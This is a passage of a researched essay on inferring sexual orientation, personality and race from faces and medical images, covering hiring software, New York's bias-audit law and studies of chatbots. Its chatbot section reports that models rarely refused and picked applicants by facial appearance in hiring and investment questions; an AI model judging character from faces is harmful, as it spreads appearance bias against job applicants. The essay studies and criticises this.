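In 2017 GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, two American gay-rights groups, called Kosinski and Wang's study "dangerous" and "flawed". This can sound inconsistent, because a program that can't detect gay people might seem harmless. Kosinski and Wang write that they would be delighted to be wrong, since humanity would then have one fewer problem.

But a useless program can do great harm if its users believe in it. Suppose the police in a country that punishes gay sex decide to question the 100 highest-scoring men out of 1,000. With Kosinski and Wang's figures, they question 47 gay men and 53 straight men. With a program that gives random scores, they question about 7 gay men and 93 straight men. Either way they question 100 men who have done nothing wrong, but the more accurate program puts more gay men in danger.

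A program can also be accurate enough to expose people even if its makers are wrong about how it works. Someone who loses his job because a program classified him by his glasses and the lighting in his photograph is harmed as much as if it had measured his jaw. This is one of Kosinski and Wang's own best points. They could have given the same warning about privacy without their claims about facial structure or hormones, because the risk does not depend on those claims.

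Critics contradict themselves if they say that a program is no better than random guessing and also that it reliably reveals who is gay. Stark and Hutson's comparison with random numbers makes it hard for them to object that a program exposes people accurately. Andrews and colleagues avoid the contradiction by arguing that wrong theories lead to wrong actions, which hurt people. Their argument explains the harm to a straight man whom the police arrest by mistake, but not to a gay man whom they identify correctly. Correct labels can be the most dangerous, as with the software that labels people as Uyghur.

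The risk is also hard to judge from dating sites, whose users are mostly open about whom they want to meet. A man who hides his orientation from the police may also avoid clothes, poses and settings that would reveal it. A program that relies on these cues may therefore be least accurate for the people it most endangers, though avoiding them would not protect anyone from a program that relied on bone structure. Nobody has tested this, and it would be hard to do so ethically.

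### Whether publishing protected anyone

Kosinski and Wang say they hesitated before publishing but decided that people deserved to know. They argue that companies and governments already had such tools, and that they had not built a new one because they used existing software and standard methods. They also say that publishing had helped before, because Facebook stopped making "Likes" public by default within weeks of Kosinski showing in 2013 that they could reveal intimate traits.

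The psychologist Alexander Todorov, who co-wrote the essay on glasses and camera angles, thought that merely discussing face reading might encourage repressive governments to try it. Leuner cites him but agreed with Kosinski that people should know the risks. Another critic, commenting on Gelman's post, objected that gay artists and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, had already been studying the danger, and found it patronising for outsiders to claim to be raising the alarm.

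It is hard to say who was right, because the same paper contained both the warning and the encouragement. A company that wanted to sell such a tool could quote the AUC of 0.91 and leave out the base rates. But without the paper, Leuner and Dawei Wang would have had no study to replicate, and much less would be known about what information these programs use.

Dawei Wang's results make the warning more serious because people who worry about a photograph often blur or cover the face, and he found that a blurred picture or a thin strip of background can still reveal something about sexual orientation. He concluded that governments and companies should be responsible for protecting people, since individuals can do little except stop posting pictures. The European Union has since banned the use of biometric data to infer sexual orientation. Kosinski and Wang doubt that any privacy law will stop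 hackers or foreign intelligence services, and argue that gay people's safety ultimately depends on their rights and on other people's tolerance.

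## Personality scores from photographs in hiring

Some nineteenth-century employers asked applicants for a phrenologist's report on their character. Employers can now buy software that rates personality from a photograph or video. In the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue*, two critics of the practice, Drage and Mackereth, say many companies score videos of candidates for the "big five" personality traits.

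The largest study of such scores is *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), by Guenzel, Kogan and two other business-school researchers. They ran the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 business-school graduates through a neural network and found that the resulting scores, which they named the "Photo Big 5", predicted the graduates' pay.

Psychologists often describe personality using five broad traits, known as the Big Five, and usually measure them with a questionnaire. The table defines the traits and shows how closely the original network's scores matched people's own questionnaire answers.

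| Trait | People with high scores tend to be | Correlation, men | Correlation, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curious and imaginative | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | Organised and responsible | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Extraversion | Sociable and assertive | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | Compassionate and trusting | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | Anxious and emotionally volatile | 0.21 | 0.28 |

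### Training a network on people's own answers

Kachur, Osin and colleagues developed the network and described it in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020). They recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through social media advertisements and offered each a free personality report. The volunteers answered 75 questions, 15 for each trait, and uploaded photographs of themselves. The researchers asked for good light, a neutral expression and no make-up. Removing careless answers and unsuitable pictures left 12,447 people and 31,367 photographs.

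The researchers used two networks in sequence. The first, trained on about 2 million internet photographs, turned each face into 128 numbers that change little between pictures of the same person. The second, trained separately for men and women, predicted questionnaire scores from those numbers. The researchers tested the predictions on 1,245 people they had kept out of the training data, and the table shows the resulting correlations.

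Some of the researchers worked for companies with an interest in the result. Biometric Update's *AI researchers say personality judgments can be made based on photographs* names one of these companies, a Russian-British start-up called BestFitMe. But Kachur and colleagues concede in their paper that the method "can hardly replace traditional personality measures" and recommend it where speed matters more than accuracy, such as when suggesting products to customers.

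### What a correlation of 0.14 or 0.36 is worth

One way to interpret a correlation is to ask how often the photo scores would put two random people in the right order. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and the correlation is r, the answer is:

chance of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

If predicted and actual scores on a trait have a correlation of 0.14, the chance of correctly telling which of two randomly chosen people scores higher is 54.5%. At a correlation of 0.36, it is 61.7%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Kachur and colleagues report 58% for their average correlation of 0.243.

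Suppose an employer has 100 male applicants and shortlists the 20 with the highest photo scores for conscientiousness. The shortlist would include about 7 of the 20 men who rate themselves most conscientious and leave out the other 13. A random shortlist would include about 4. If the employer shortlisted women for openness instead, it would pick about 5 of the 20 who rate themselves most open.

Other people's judgements are not very accurate either. Kachur and colleagues cite research in which strangers' ratings correlated with people's own answers at −0.01 to 0.29, and ratings by relatives and colleagues at 0.30 to 0.49. The network therefore does about as well as a perceptive stranger, but worse than most people who know the applicant.

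Guenzel and colleagues used a newer version of the network, based on 128,453 people, so the published correlations may not describe it exactly. In slides about the research, they compare its scores with survey answers from 544 men and 380 women. The average correlation was only 0.166 for men and 0.186 for women, enough to put about 55% of pairs of men and 56% of pairs of women in the right order.

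The men's photo scores also correlate with each other in unexpected ways. Among Kachur and colleagues' male volunteers, those who rated themselves more conscientious tended to rate themselves more agreeable (a correlation of 0.41) and slightly less open (−0.12). Among the male graduates, those with higher photo scores for conscientiousness tended to score lower for agreeableness (−0.30) and higher for openness (0.64). A reversal this large raises doubts about whether the men's scores measure the traits they are named after, even though American business graduates may differ from Russian volunteers. The women's scores do not show this reversal.

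### Pay among 96,000 graduates

Guenzel and colleagues got their data from Revelio Labs, a company that collects LinkedIn profiles. They chose people who had completed a full-time MBA at one of 110 leading American schools between 2000 and 2023 and then started work in the United States. The network produced scores for 70,593 men and 26,316 women.

For each sex, the researchers found the combination of the five scores that best predicted pay in the first job after the MBA. They then compared the 20% of graduates with the highest predicted pay to the 20% with the lowest. They call the top group's personalities "desirable", but this means only that people with such scores had better-paid jobs in this sample. The table gives the pay gaps from the March 2025 version.

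| What the researchers allowed for | Gap, men | Gap, women |
|---|---|---|
| Year of graduation | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Also race, age, attractiveness, features of the photograph and business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Also occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The researchers acknowledge that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained. The abstract of the later version, by Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), states that the scores have predictive power comparable to race, attractiveness and educational background. It adds that people earn more when their traits suit their occupation.

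The researchers used pay estimates from Revelio, not observed salaries. Revelio's proprietary model estimates pay from details such as job title, company, location, experience and seniority. Two graduates who have the same job at the same bank and match on everything else in the model get the same estimate, even if one earns $30,000 more. The gaps in estimated pay therefore show that photo scores are related to the kinds of jobs people hold, but they cannot show that employers pay people with "desirable" faces more for the same job.

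Some of the researchers' comparisons make the effect look larger than it is. They say the 1.4% more pay that goes with a one standard deviation rise in men's attractiveness is substantially smaller than the 4.3% gap. But the 4.3% gap is between opposite ends of the sample. If attractiveness follows a bell curve, its top and bottom fifths differ by about 2.8 standard deviations, so the equivalent pay gap for attractiveness is 3.9%.

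Chance also contributes to the gap, because the researchers chose the best combination of scores and measured the gap in the same people. Given how much pay varies in the sample, five random numbers for each graduate would typically have produced a gap of about 1% for men and 2% for women. Most of the main result remains after allowing for this.

Chance could more easily explain the results of a smaller test. In records of 1,374 students from several top schools, the researchers found pay gaps of 22% for men and about 16% for women, which barely changed when they allowed for grades and test scores. But in a group of 400 women whose pay varied as much as in the main sample, five random numbers for each woman would typically produce a gap of about 15%.

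### Genes, hormones and haircuts

Both teams suggest three possible links between faces and personality. Genes or hormones might influence both, or people's personalities might be shaped by how others react to their faces. Kachur and colleagues add that habitual expressions may leave wrinkles or develop certain muscles. Neither team tested these explanations, and Guenzel and colleagues explicitly leave them to other researchers.

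The genetic argument relies on research that attributes 30% to 60% of the variation in the Big Five to genes. Genes also shape the face, but not necessarily the same ones. For example, people inherit both their blood group and their eye colour, but eye colour is a poor guide to blood group.

The hormonal argument has the same weakness as Wang and Kosinski's explanation of sexual orientation, because nobody measured the hormones of the people in the photographs. Kachur and colleagues cite several papers that link wide faces to aggression or risk-taking, but also a 2017 paper in which Kosinski found that facial width did not predict how people described their own behaviour. They call earlier results on faces and the Big Five "inconsistent across studies and hardly replicable".

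There is more direct evidence that other people's reactions matter. PsyPost's *Early physical attractiveness predicts a more socially effective personality in adulthood* describes research that included 6,789 British people. Their teachers rated their looks at ages 7 and 11, and they completed a personality survey at about 50. The link between early looks and adult personality fits the idea that children become more confident when others treat them warmly. But children from comfortable homes may also look healthier and have other reasons to be confident.

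Social class could affect the hiring study in a similar way. Parents with money can pay for straight teeth and good skin care, and can also help their children find well-paid jobs. Guenzel and colleagues controlled for business school, race, smiling, glasses, blur and digital editing, but not for parents' income, camera angle or whether a professional took the picture. Kachur and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of make-up, angle and other choices from those of the face.

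Many of the photographs may also have been taken after the men started the jobs that the pictures are said to predict. The men finished their MBAs at about 30 on average, but software estimated their average age in the photographs at 34. By then, a graduate with a well-paid job could have bought a better suit and a better portrait.

The researchers have a partial answer to this. For 273 people, they compared LinkedIn pictures with business-school directory pictures taken an average of eight years earlier. People with higher scores in one picture usually had higher scores in the other. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend mainly on the photographer or on how someone looked that day. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and these may partly reflect class and grooming habits, which may also last eight years.

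Employers' own prejudices are the hardest confounder to remove. Suppose recruiters prefer men with square jaws, who are no more conscientious than anyone else. If the network gives these men high scores for conscientiousness, the scores will predict who gets the best-paid jobs without measuring how the men behave. A company that then hired by the scores would repeat the recruiters' prejudice and could cite the pay data as proof that the method worked.

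Employers seem to reward looks. *When Does Beauty Pay?*, another study of MBA graduates, found that attractive graduates had a 2.4% advantage over 15 years, worth $2,508 a year. Guenzel and colleagues controlled for attractiveness, but recruiters may also prefer faces that look competent or trustworthy. They could have asked strangers to rate the photographs for these traits and checked whether the photo scores still predicted pay after controlling for those ratings. Job performance records would be an even better test, particularly for jobs where the employer had never seen the applicant's face.

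### The researchers' case and their warnings

Guenzel and colleagues make a reasonable case for using the scores in research. Personality surveys are expensive, so few cover many people's careers in detail. Applicants can also fake their answers, and the researchers note that a web search finds guides to beating Pymetrics, a set of behavioural tests that employers of MBA graduates commonly use. Photographs are quick to score, and the scores correlated only weakly with grades and test results, so they might add new information.

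Face scores may not keep their advantage over surveys, which applicants can fake. The researchers concede that if companies widely used face scores, applicants might edit their pictures or even have cosmetic surgery. Small errors in the scores can average out in research on thousands of people, but not when an employer is deciding about one applicant.

Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* criticised the study as a revival of phrenology. The comparison is unfair to the network's developers in one respect, because they tested it on people who were not in its training data. It applies better to an employer who treats a weak correlation as knowledge of someone's character.

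The researchers oppose this use, or at least decline to support it. They call inferring personality from faces "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form", because it judges individuals by features they can hardly change. They ask whether it would be ethical to reject some white men because their faces predict less desirable personalities than other white men's faces do. They also worry that people would have less reason to improve themselves if the improvement did not show in their faces. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, also says the study should not be taken as support for using such scores in employment decisions.

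The abstract of the 2025 version, by contrast, called the measure "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes". The 2026 abstract drops this phrase and warns about the growing use of such scores in screening. An employer doesn't need the researchers' approval or software, since anyone can now ask a chatbot to judge a face.

### HireVue's facial analysis

HireVue, an American company, had already used faces to assess job applicants on a large scale. Applicants recorded video answers to set questions, and HireVue's software rated the applicants for employers. *Consumer Cases*, by the American privacy group EPIC, quotes the company's claims that it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each video and that its assessments would reveal "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes".

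*HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, published by SHRM, an association of human-resources managers, explains that HireVue's software scored facial movements such as smiling and frowning. Lindsey Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, said that these correlated with job performance in some customer-facing roles. This is more plausible than inferring character from the shape of a jaw, because smiling can be part of a shop assistant's job, but someone who smiles at a webcam may not be kind to customers. Merve Hickok, a former human-resources manager who speaks on AI ethics, objected that expressions vary with culture and disability, and that nobody had independently validated facial analysis as a predictor of success at work.

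EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, about a year before HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis. HireVue (2021) said it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments in early 2020. Its internal research had found that facial analysis added little once its analysis of applicants' words had improved. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told SHRM that facial analysis also "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people".

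It is hard to say which reason mattered more, but HireVue's research is useful evidence against facial analysis because the company had a commercial reason to find that its product worked. The research also suggests testing whether Photo Big 5 scores add anything to a good interview. Guenzel and colleagues compared the scores with grades and examination results, but not with a good interview, from which an employer might already learn most of the same information.

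HireVue announced the withdrawal together with an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, which concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors had examined only one representative assessment, for early-career applicants, and their conclusion does not address whether the scores identified good workers.

HireVue's withdrawal of facial analysis did not settle the dispute about what else in a recording an employer may score. EPIC (2021) complained that the company would go on analysing speech, intonation and behaviour. Parker replied that the company mainly assessed answer transcripts and did not analyse accents, while Zuloaga said pauses and tone were small factors under review.

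### New York City's bias audits

New York City regulates hiring software through Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices. An independent auditor must do the audit, and employers must publish a summary of the results. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so it would cover many uses of a personality score from a photograph.

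The audit compares groups by an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 80 of the men and 45 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

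The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a figure of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender. They do not cover age or disability, for example, although disability can affect facial expression.

Enforcement was weak at first. The state Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he found it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state auditors found 17.

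The law is hard to enforce because officials depend on employers to reveal that they use such tools. According to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Job applicants often do not know software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

Even so, the law may have changed some behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers avoided the tools altogether, although nobody was enforcing the law. The city promised improvements after the state's audit. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which had a new commissioner and more money and staff. That warning was about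 the department's work in general, so it is weak evidence about how the city will enforce this law.

The city's bias audit only measures disparities between groups, so better enforcement would still not show whether a score is valid. In the example above, the employer could raise the women's impact ratio to 1 by selecting 15 more women, even if the 140 people selected would do the job no better than the 210 rejected.

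Photo scores could pass this kind of audit easily. Guenzel and colleagues' network scores men and women separately, and the average for conscientiousness was 0.54 for men and 0.55 for women. A tool that used only this score would have an impact ratio close to 1 for sex, whatever the score measured. The researchers also say developers can program screening software to produce equal outcomes for demographic groups. American law limits how they may do this by forbidding employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex.

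### Whether a test relates to the job

Federal employment law can require a hiring test to be related to the job, which the city's audit does not check. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina power company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they predicted how well people did the work. The Court ruled that an employer could not use such requirements unless they were related to the job, even if the employer had not intended to discriminate.

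Congress later wrote this principle into the Civil Rights Act. If a worker shows that a test disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer must show that the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful test that excluded fewer people. In 1978, federal agencies adopted guidelines that treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

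A test can be valid even if its selection ratio is unequal. A removal firm that asks applicants to lift a 30-kilogram box may select fewer women than men, but lifting boxes is part of the job. The city's audit would show the low ratio, while a court would also consider whether the test matched the work.

The Photo Big 5 would need stronger evidence to pass the federal test. An employer could gather it by scoring applicants' photographs, hiring without looking at the scores, and later comparing them with records of each hire's performance. The correlation would probably be small. Suppose photo scores correlate at 0.36 with self-rated conscientiousness, which correlates at 0.2 with job performance. If the photograph is related to performance only through conscientiousness, the expected correlation is 0.36 × 0.2, or about 0.07. Of two applicants, the one with the higher photo score would then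 perform better about 52% of the time.

However, under this part of the law an employer has to defend a test only after someone shows that it disproportionately excludes a protected group. An employer whose photo scores selected equal shares of every group might never have to show that the scores had anything to do with the job. Federal agencies have also become less likely to bring claims of disproportionate exclusion, since President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give such claims low priority, but workers can still sue.

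## Chatbots that judge character from a face

Anyone can upload two photographs to a chatbot that accepts images, ask which person looks more trustworthy and get an answer in seconds. The user doesn't need thousands of volunteers to train a personality network, as Kachur and colleagues did, or have to buy software, as HireVue's customers did. The chatbot's developer did not design it for this, so there is no face-reading product for an auditor to examine.

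In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed pairs of faces to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials, all four usually chose the face that people would be expected to find more competent.

### Faces designed to look competent or trustworthy

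People form an impression of a stranger's character after seeing a face for a tenth of a second, and a longer look makes them more confident. Psychologists have found this even in the youngest children they have tested. People also tend to agree about who looks trustworthy.

This agreement lets psychologists work out which features create an impression. In earlier research, they collected ratings of many faces, identified the shapes and textures that went with high ratings, and altered computer-generated faces to have more or less of them. Lehr and colleagues used ten of these faces for competence and ten for trustworthiness, each in several versions. They paired versions that were 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart on the relevant features (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), so the two faces in a pair looked like versions of the same person.

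In the first experiment, the researchers showed GPT-4o 30 pairs of faces. For each pair, they asked it to pick the more competent face ten times and the more incompetent face ten times. Each face came first in half the trials, in case the model favoured a position. The researchers told the models to rely on their instincts when uncertain.

The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the expected face, meaning the one that fits people's impressions. Guessing would give 50%.

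| Question | 2 apart | 4 apart | 6 apart | All pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is more competent or incompetent? | 70.0% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 87.8% | 7.2 |
| Who is more trustworthy or untrustworthy? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 97.0% | 72.7% | 2.7 |
| Who is more likely to have committed a crime? | 52.8% | 62.2% | 91.1% | 68.7% | 2.2 |
| Whom should we hire, fund or trust with savings? | 48.3% | 87.8% | 89.4% | 75.2% | 3.0 |

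The odds ratio compares the odds that GPT-4o chose the expected face with the even odds of a guess. For competence it is 0.878 ÷ 0.122, or about 7.2. Lehr and colleagues call a ratio above 4 a large effect. GPT-4o also chose the expected face about three-quarters of the time for related traits such as "hardworking" and "sincere".

### Criminals, university presidents and monkeys

The questions about crime asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. The researchers first tried a larger set of questions and dropped those that GPT-4o's safeguards blocked, so the 68.7% covers only questions the model would answer.

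The decision questions were about whom to hire as president of a large university, whose start-up to fund and who should manage a retirement portfolio. The newer models' answers to these questions followed appearances more closely than GPT-4o's did, even though they reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Competence | Decisions | Decisions, most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
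| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

In these trials, the models had only faces to judge from. A real recruiter would also supply CVs, and the study does not show how much a face would influence the models' judgments if they had a CV too. Researchers could test this by attaching different faces to the same CV.

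To test whether GPT-4o had simply memorised labels for these faces, the researchers also showed it photographs of ten rhesus macaques. People had rated five of them as nice and five as mean. GPT-4o chose the nice monkey as more trustworthy in 66% of 150 trials, an odds ratio of 1.9. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the trials used only 25 pairs, each shown six times. If GPT-4o usually repeated its answer, the result is comparable to choosing the nice monkey in 16 or 17 of 25 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well 5% to 11% of the time.

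The human faces provide better evidence against memorisation. A model that had memorised labels should have told similar faces apart as well as very different ones, but GPT-4o did much worse on the similar pairs. It also could not identify where the faces came from.

### Why agreeing with people is not accuracy

The 87.8% figure measures how closely GPT-4o's choices match people's impressions, which may be wrong. It does not measure how accurately the model judges competence, because the faces were computer-generated, as in Datta and colleagues' research, and did not belong to real people.

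In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) applied a beauty filter to photographs of 462 real people, all with neutral expressions, identical clothing and plain backgrounds. They then asked seven openly available models 91 either-or questions about each version, such as whether the person was confident or insecure. They found that the models attributed positive traits more often to the more attractive faces in 94.8% of the relevant scenarios.

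A filter does not change a person's intelligence, so if it changes a model's answer about that person's intelligence, at least one of the two answers must be wrong. The 94.8% figure does not show how large the changes were, and the seven models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT judged which of two people looked more intelligent, sociable or confident. It chose the more attractive face for at least one of these three traits in 92.5% of comparisons, only slightly more than the 87.5% expected from choosing at random for each trait.

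Lehr and colleagues suggest that models may exaggerate human bias. From earlier ratings, they estimate that people would choose the more competent-looking face about 63% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. They acknowledge that the gap could reflect more uniform answers rather than a stronger bias. For example, if 63 of 100 recruiters preferred one of two faces, a model that had learned only which face most recruiters prefer would choose that face every time.

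Uniform answers can also be harmful. The applicant with the second face appeals to 37 of the 100 recruiters, but if they all consult the same model, they all get advice against her.

### Where the models get their impressions

Kachur and colleagues trained their network on people's answers about themselves, but chatbots probably learn strangers' opinions. Lehr and colleagues think text is the most likely source, because people who judge others by their looks also write about them. They can't rule out that the models learned from labelled faces.

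Text alone seems unlikely to teach a model to judge character from a face, because the model also has to connect the word "trustworthy" with a pattern of pixels. Captioned photographs could teach it that connection. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examines CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. Human-like impressions of trustworthiness appeared only in the models trained on the largest dataset. The more widely people in a society shared a bias, the more strongly the models reflected it. If chatbots learn in a similar way, training them on more pictures and captions of the same kind will not remove these impressions.

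### Asking for evidence of personality

A video shows how someone behaves, which should be a better guide to personality than a still face. *Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 27 models could support their personality ratings with evidence from behaviour, using 1,104 fifteen-second clips of people talking. Each model rated the speakers on the Big Five traits, explained its ratings and answered multiple-choice questions about the speakers' behaviour, such as when a gesture occurred.

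The researchers then took the clips for which a model had rated at least three of the five traits correctly, and calculated the share in which it got fewer than half of the questions about behaviour right. They call this share the "prejudice rate". It averaged 51% across the models, and was 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16% for GPT-5.5, 41% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 70% for GPT-4o.

This is a useful warning against trusting a model because its ratings look right, but "prejudice rate" is too strong a name. Someone may correctly notice that a friend is nervous without being able to say at which second he touched his collar. A model's answers to the questions don't prove whether it judged by looks or by behaviour.

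The ratings that counted as correct were also crowd workers' impressions of the speakers, so a model could detect every gesture and match those ratings but still be wrong about the person.

Other researchers build face-reading programs on purpose. The developers of GlanceFace, the model that predicts perceived personality, want robots to use it to decide how to address a person who has not yet spoken. According to *Knowing You at First Glance*, the model assigns each person one of the 16 Myers-Briggs types, which combine four either-or preferences such as introversion or extraversion. It interprets the face partly with a general vision-language model.

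The developers trained GlanceFace on 568,675 pictures of 3,092 people, mostly celebrities, and took the labels from a website where users vote on personality types. Given all the pictures of each of 216 new people, GlanceFace chose the type voters favoured 26% of the time. Random guessing among 16 types would be right about 6% of the time, though always choosing the most common type would probably do better.

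GlanceFace was right about 77% of the time on one of the four preferences, sensing or intuition. But the published scores imply that at least 70% of the test group had the same label, so a program that gave everyone that label would have done nearly as well. The voters may also have seen the celebrities' films and interviews, so their votes may not be first impressions of a face.

### Race, gender and the shape of a face

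Lehr and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research on gender, in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated professions but did not rate male candidates more highly when it advised on hiring. They conclude that developers have trained models to avoid well-known biases, but not those that get less attention.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, Banaji compares the models to people, who have implicit associations beneath their stated views. A simpler explanation is that developers trained the models on many questions about race and gender but few about jaw shape.

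This explanation is plausible, but the 13 experiments did not test it directly because they did not compare faces of different races or sexes. The contrast therefore depends on studies designed to answer different questions. Part of it could be due to the format Lehr and colleagues used, which made the models choose between two faces. A model that avoids racial stereotypes in ordinary conversation might still show them when it has to choose. Gulati and colleagues also required a choice and found gender, age and race biases in a significant portion of their scenarios, but their models were smaller and may have had weaker safeguards. A fair test would use the same model and instructions for pairs of faces that differ in race, sex or facial shape.

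Facial bias can also be a form of gender bias. Lehr and colleagues cite research in which people saw competent-looking faces as more masculine. A model that treated male and female names equally could still favour masculine faces, so removing names from job applications but leaving the photographs would not eliminate the bias.

### What providers forbid and what the models do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from evaluating or classifying people by their personal traits or biometric data. They also forbid using personal traits or profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Customers may not automate high-stakes employment decisions without human review.

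Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is narrower on faces. It bans biometric systems that infer race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, but does not list competence or personality. It also bans rating people's trustworthiness without notification or consent, and any use of Anthropic's models to suggest decisions in criminal justice. For hiring, it requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation and the employer to tell applicants that it used AI. A recruiter who met these conditions might be allowed to ask Claude which applicant looks more capable.

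Human review offers limited protection, because reviewers also form first impressions from faces. If a model recommends the more competent-looking of two applicants, a recruiter who sees both faces may well agree.

A model may answer a question even when asking it breaks the company's rules for customers. None of the four models reliably refused to judge the faces. For hiring and investment decisions, the researchers report 529 trials for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 540 for each of the others. Even if the 11 missing trials were all refusals, Claude would have refused only about 2% of the time.

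This does not show how often the models would judge real people. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about the faces, it consistently identified them as computer-generated. Gulati and colleagues report that GPT-4 often declined to respond to a picture of a single face. A model might therefore refuse to judge a real applicant but still compare two artificial faces. Testing this would require photographs of real people who had agreed to their use.

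The companies' published safety tests do not settle the question either. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.1, called a system card, says the model generally performed about as well as its predecessors when given forbidden combinations of text and images. Such a general score does not show whether a model will pick the more trustworthy of two strangers.

OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5 that it has moved from outright refusals to "safe-completions", which are meant to be as helpful as safety allows. A safe answer to the hiring question would explain that a face doesn't show how competent someone is. GPT-5 instead recommended the more competent-looking person 97% of the time, although the experiment asked it to choose.

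Lehr and colleagues want developers to test models for face-based judgements before releasing them. They also suggest keeping facial images out of high-stakes AI decisions. Employers can do this with current models by removing photographs from applications or giving the model only the transcript of an interview.

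## Race in X-rays and in audits of face software

Employers can leave photographs out of a hiring decision, but software that reads X-rays needs the images. Radiologists generally believed that X-rays did not reveal a patient's race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that a computer could identify it from them with an AUC of up to 0.99.

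The researchers used three large collections of chest X-rays, from about 209,000 patients in total, and smaller sets of CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of necks and hands. The models learned to predict patients' self-reported race. The choices were Asian, Black and white for chest X-rays, and just Black and white for the other images. The researchers left out Hispanic patients, whom the collections recorded in different ways, and groups with too few patients, such as Native Americans.

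| Images | AUC, new patients from the same collection | AUC, patients from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.92 | – |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | – |

The results in the last column are the most impressive, because a model that had learned only one hospital's imaging practices should have done badly on another hospital's images.

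### Explanations that failed

The researchers tested whether the models were relying on a simple proxy for race, such as a possible difference in average weight between Black and white patients. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. The patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, as did breast density combined with age. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The models also did well on X-rays with no sign of disease, and on X-rays from which the researchers had removed the brightest areas, which are mostly bone.

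A model trained on data in which diseases were equally common in each race had an AUC of 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Disease may have supplied more of the signal than the other tests suggest, or the balanced dataset may have been too small to train a good model. The researchers write in the paper's summary that the detection "is not due to proxies", but they accept in their discussion that a combination of proxies could explain part of it.

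They also degraded the images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, and the model still beat chance at 4 by 4. It scored 0.74 to 0.80 on images with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. One filter left only fine texture, and the radiologists on the team could not tell that the result was an X-ray, but the model still identified race well. In most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. Dawei Wang had found that dating photographs differed in overall brightness, but here average brightness predicted race no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50.

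### Why this does not revive biological race

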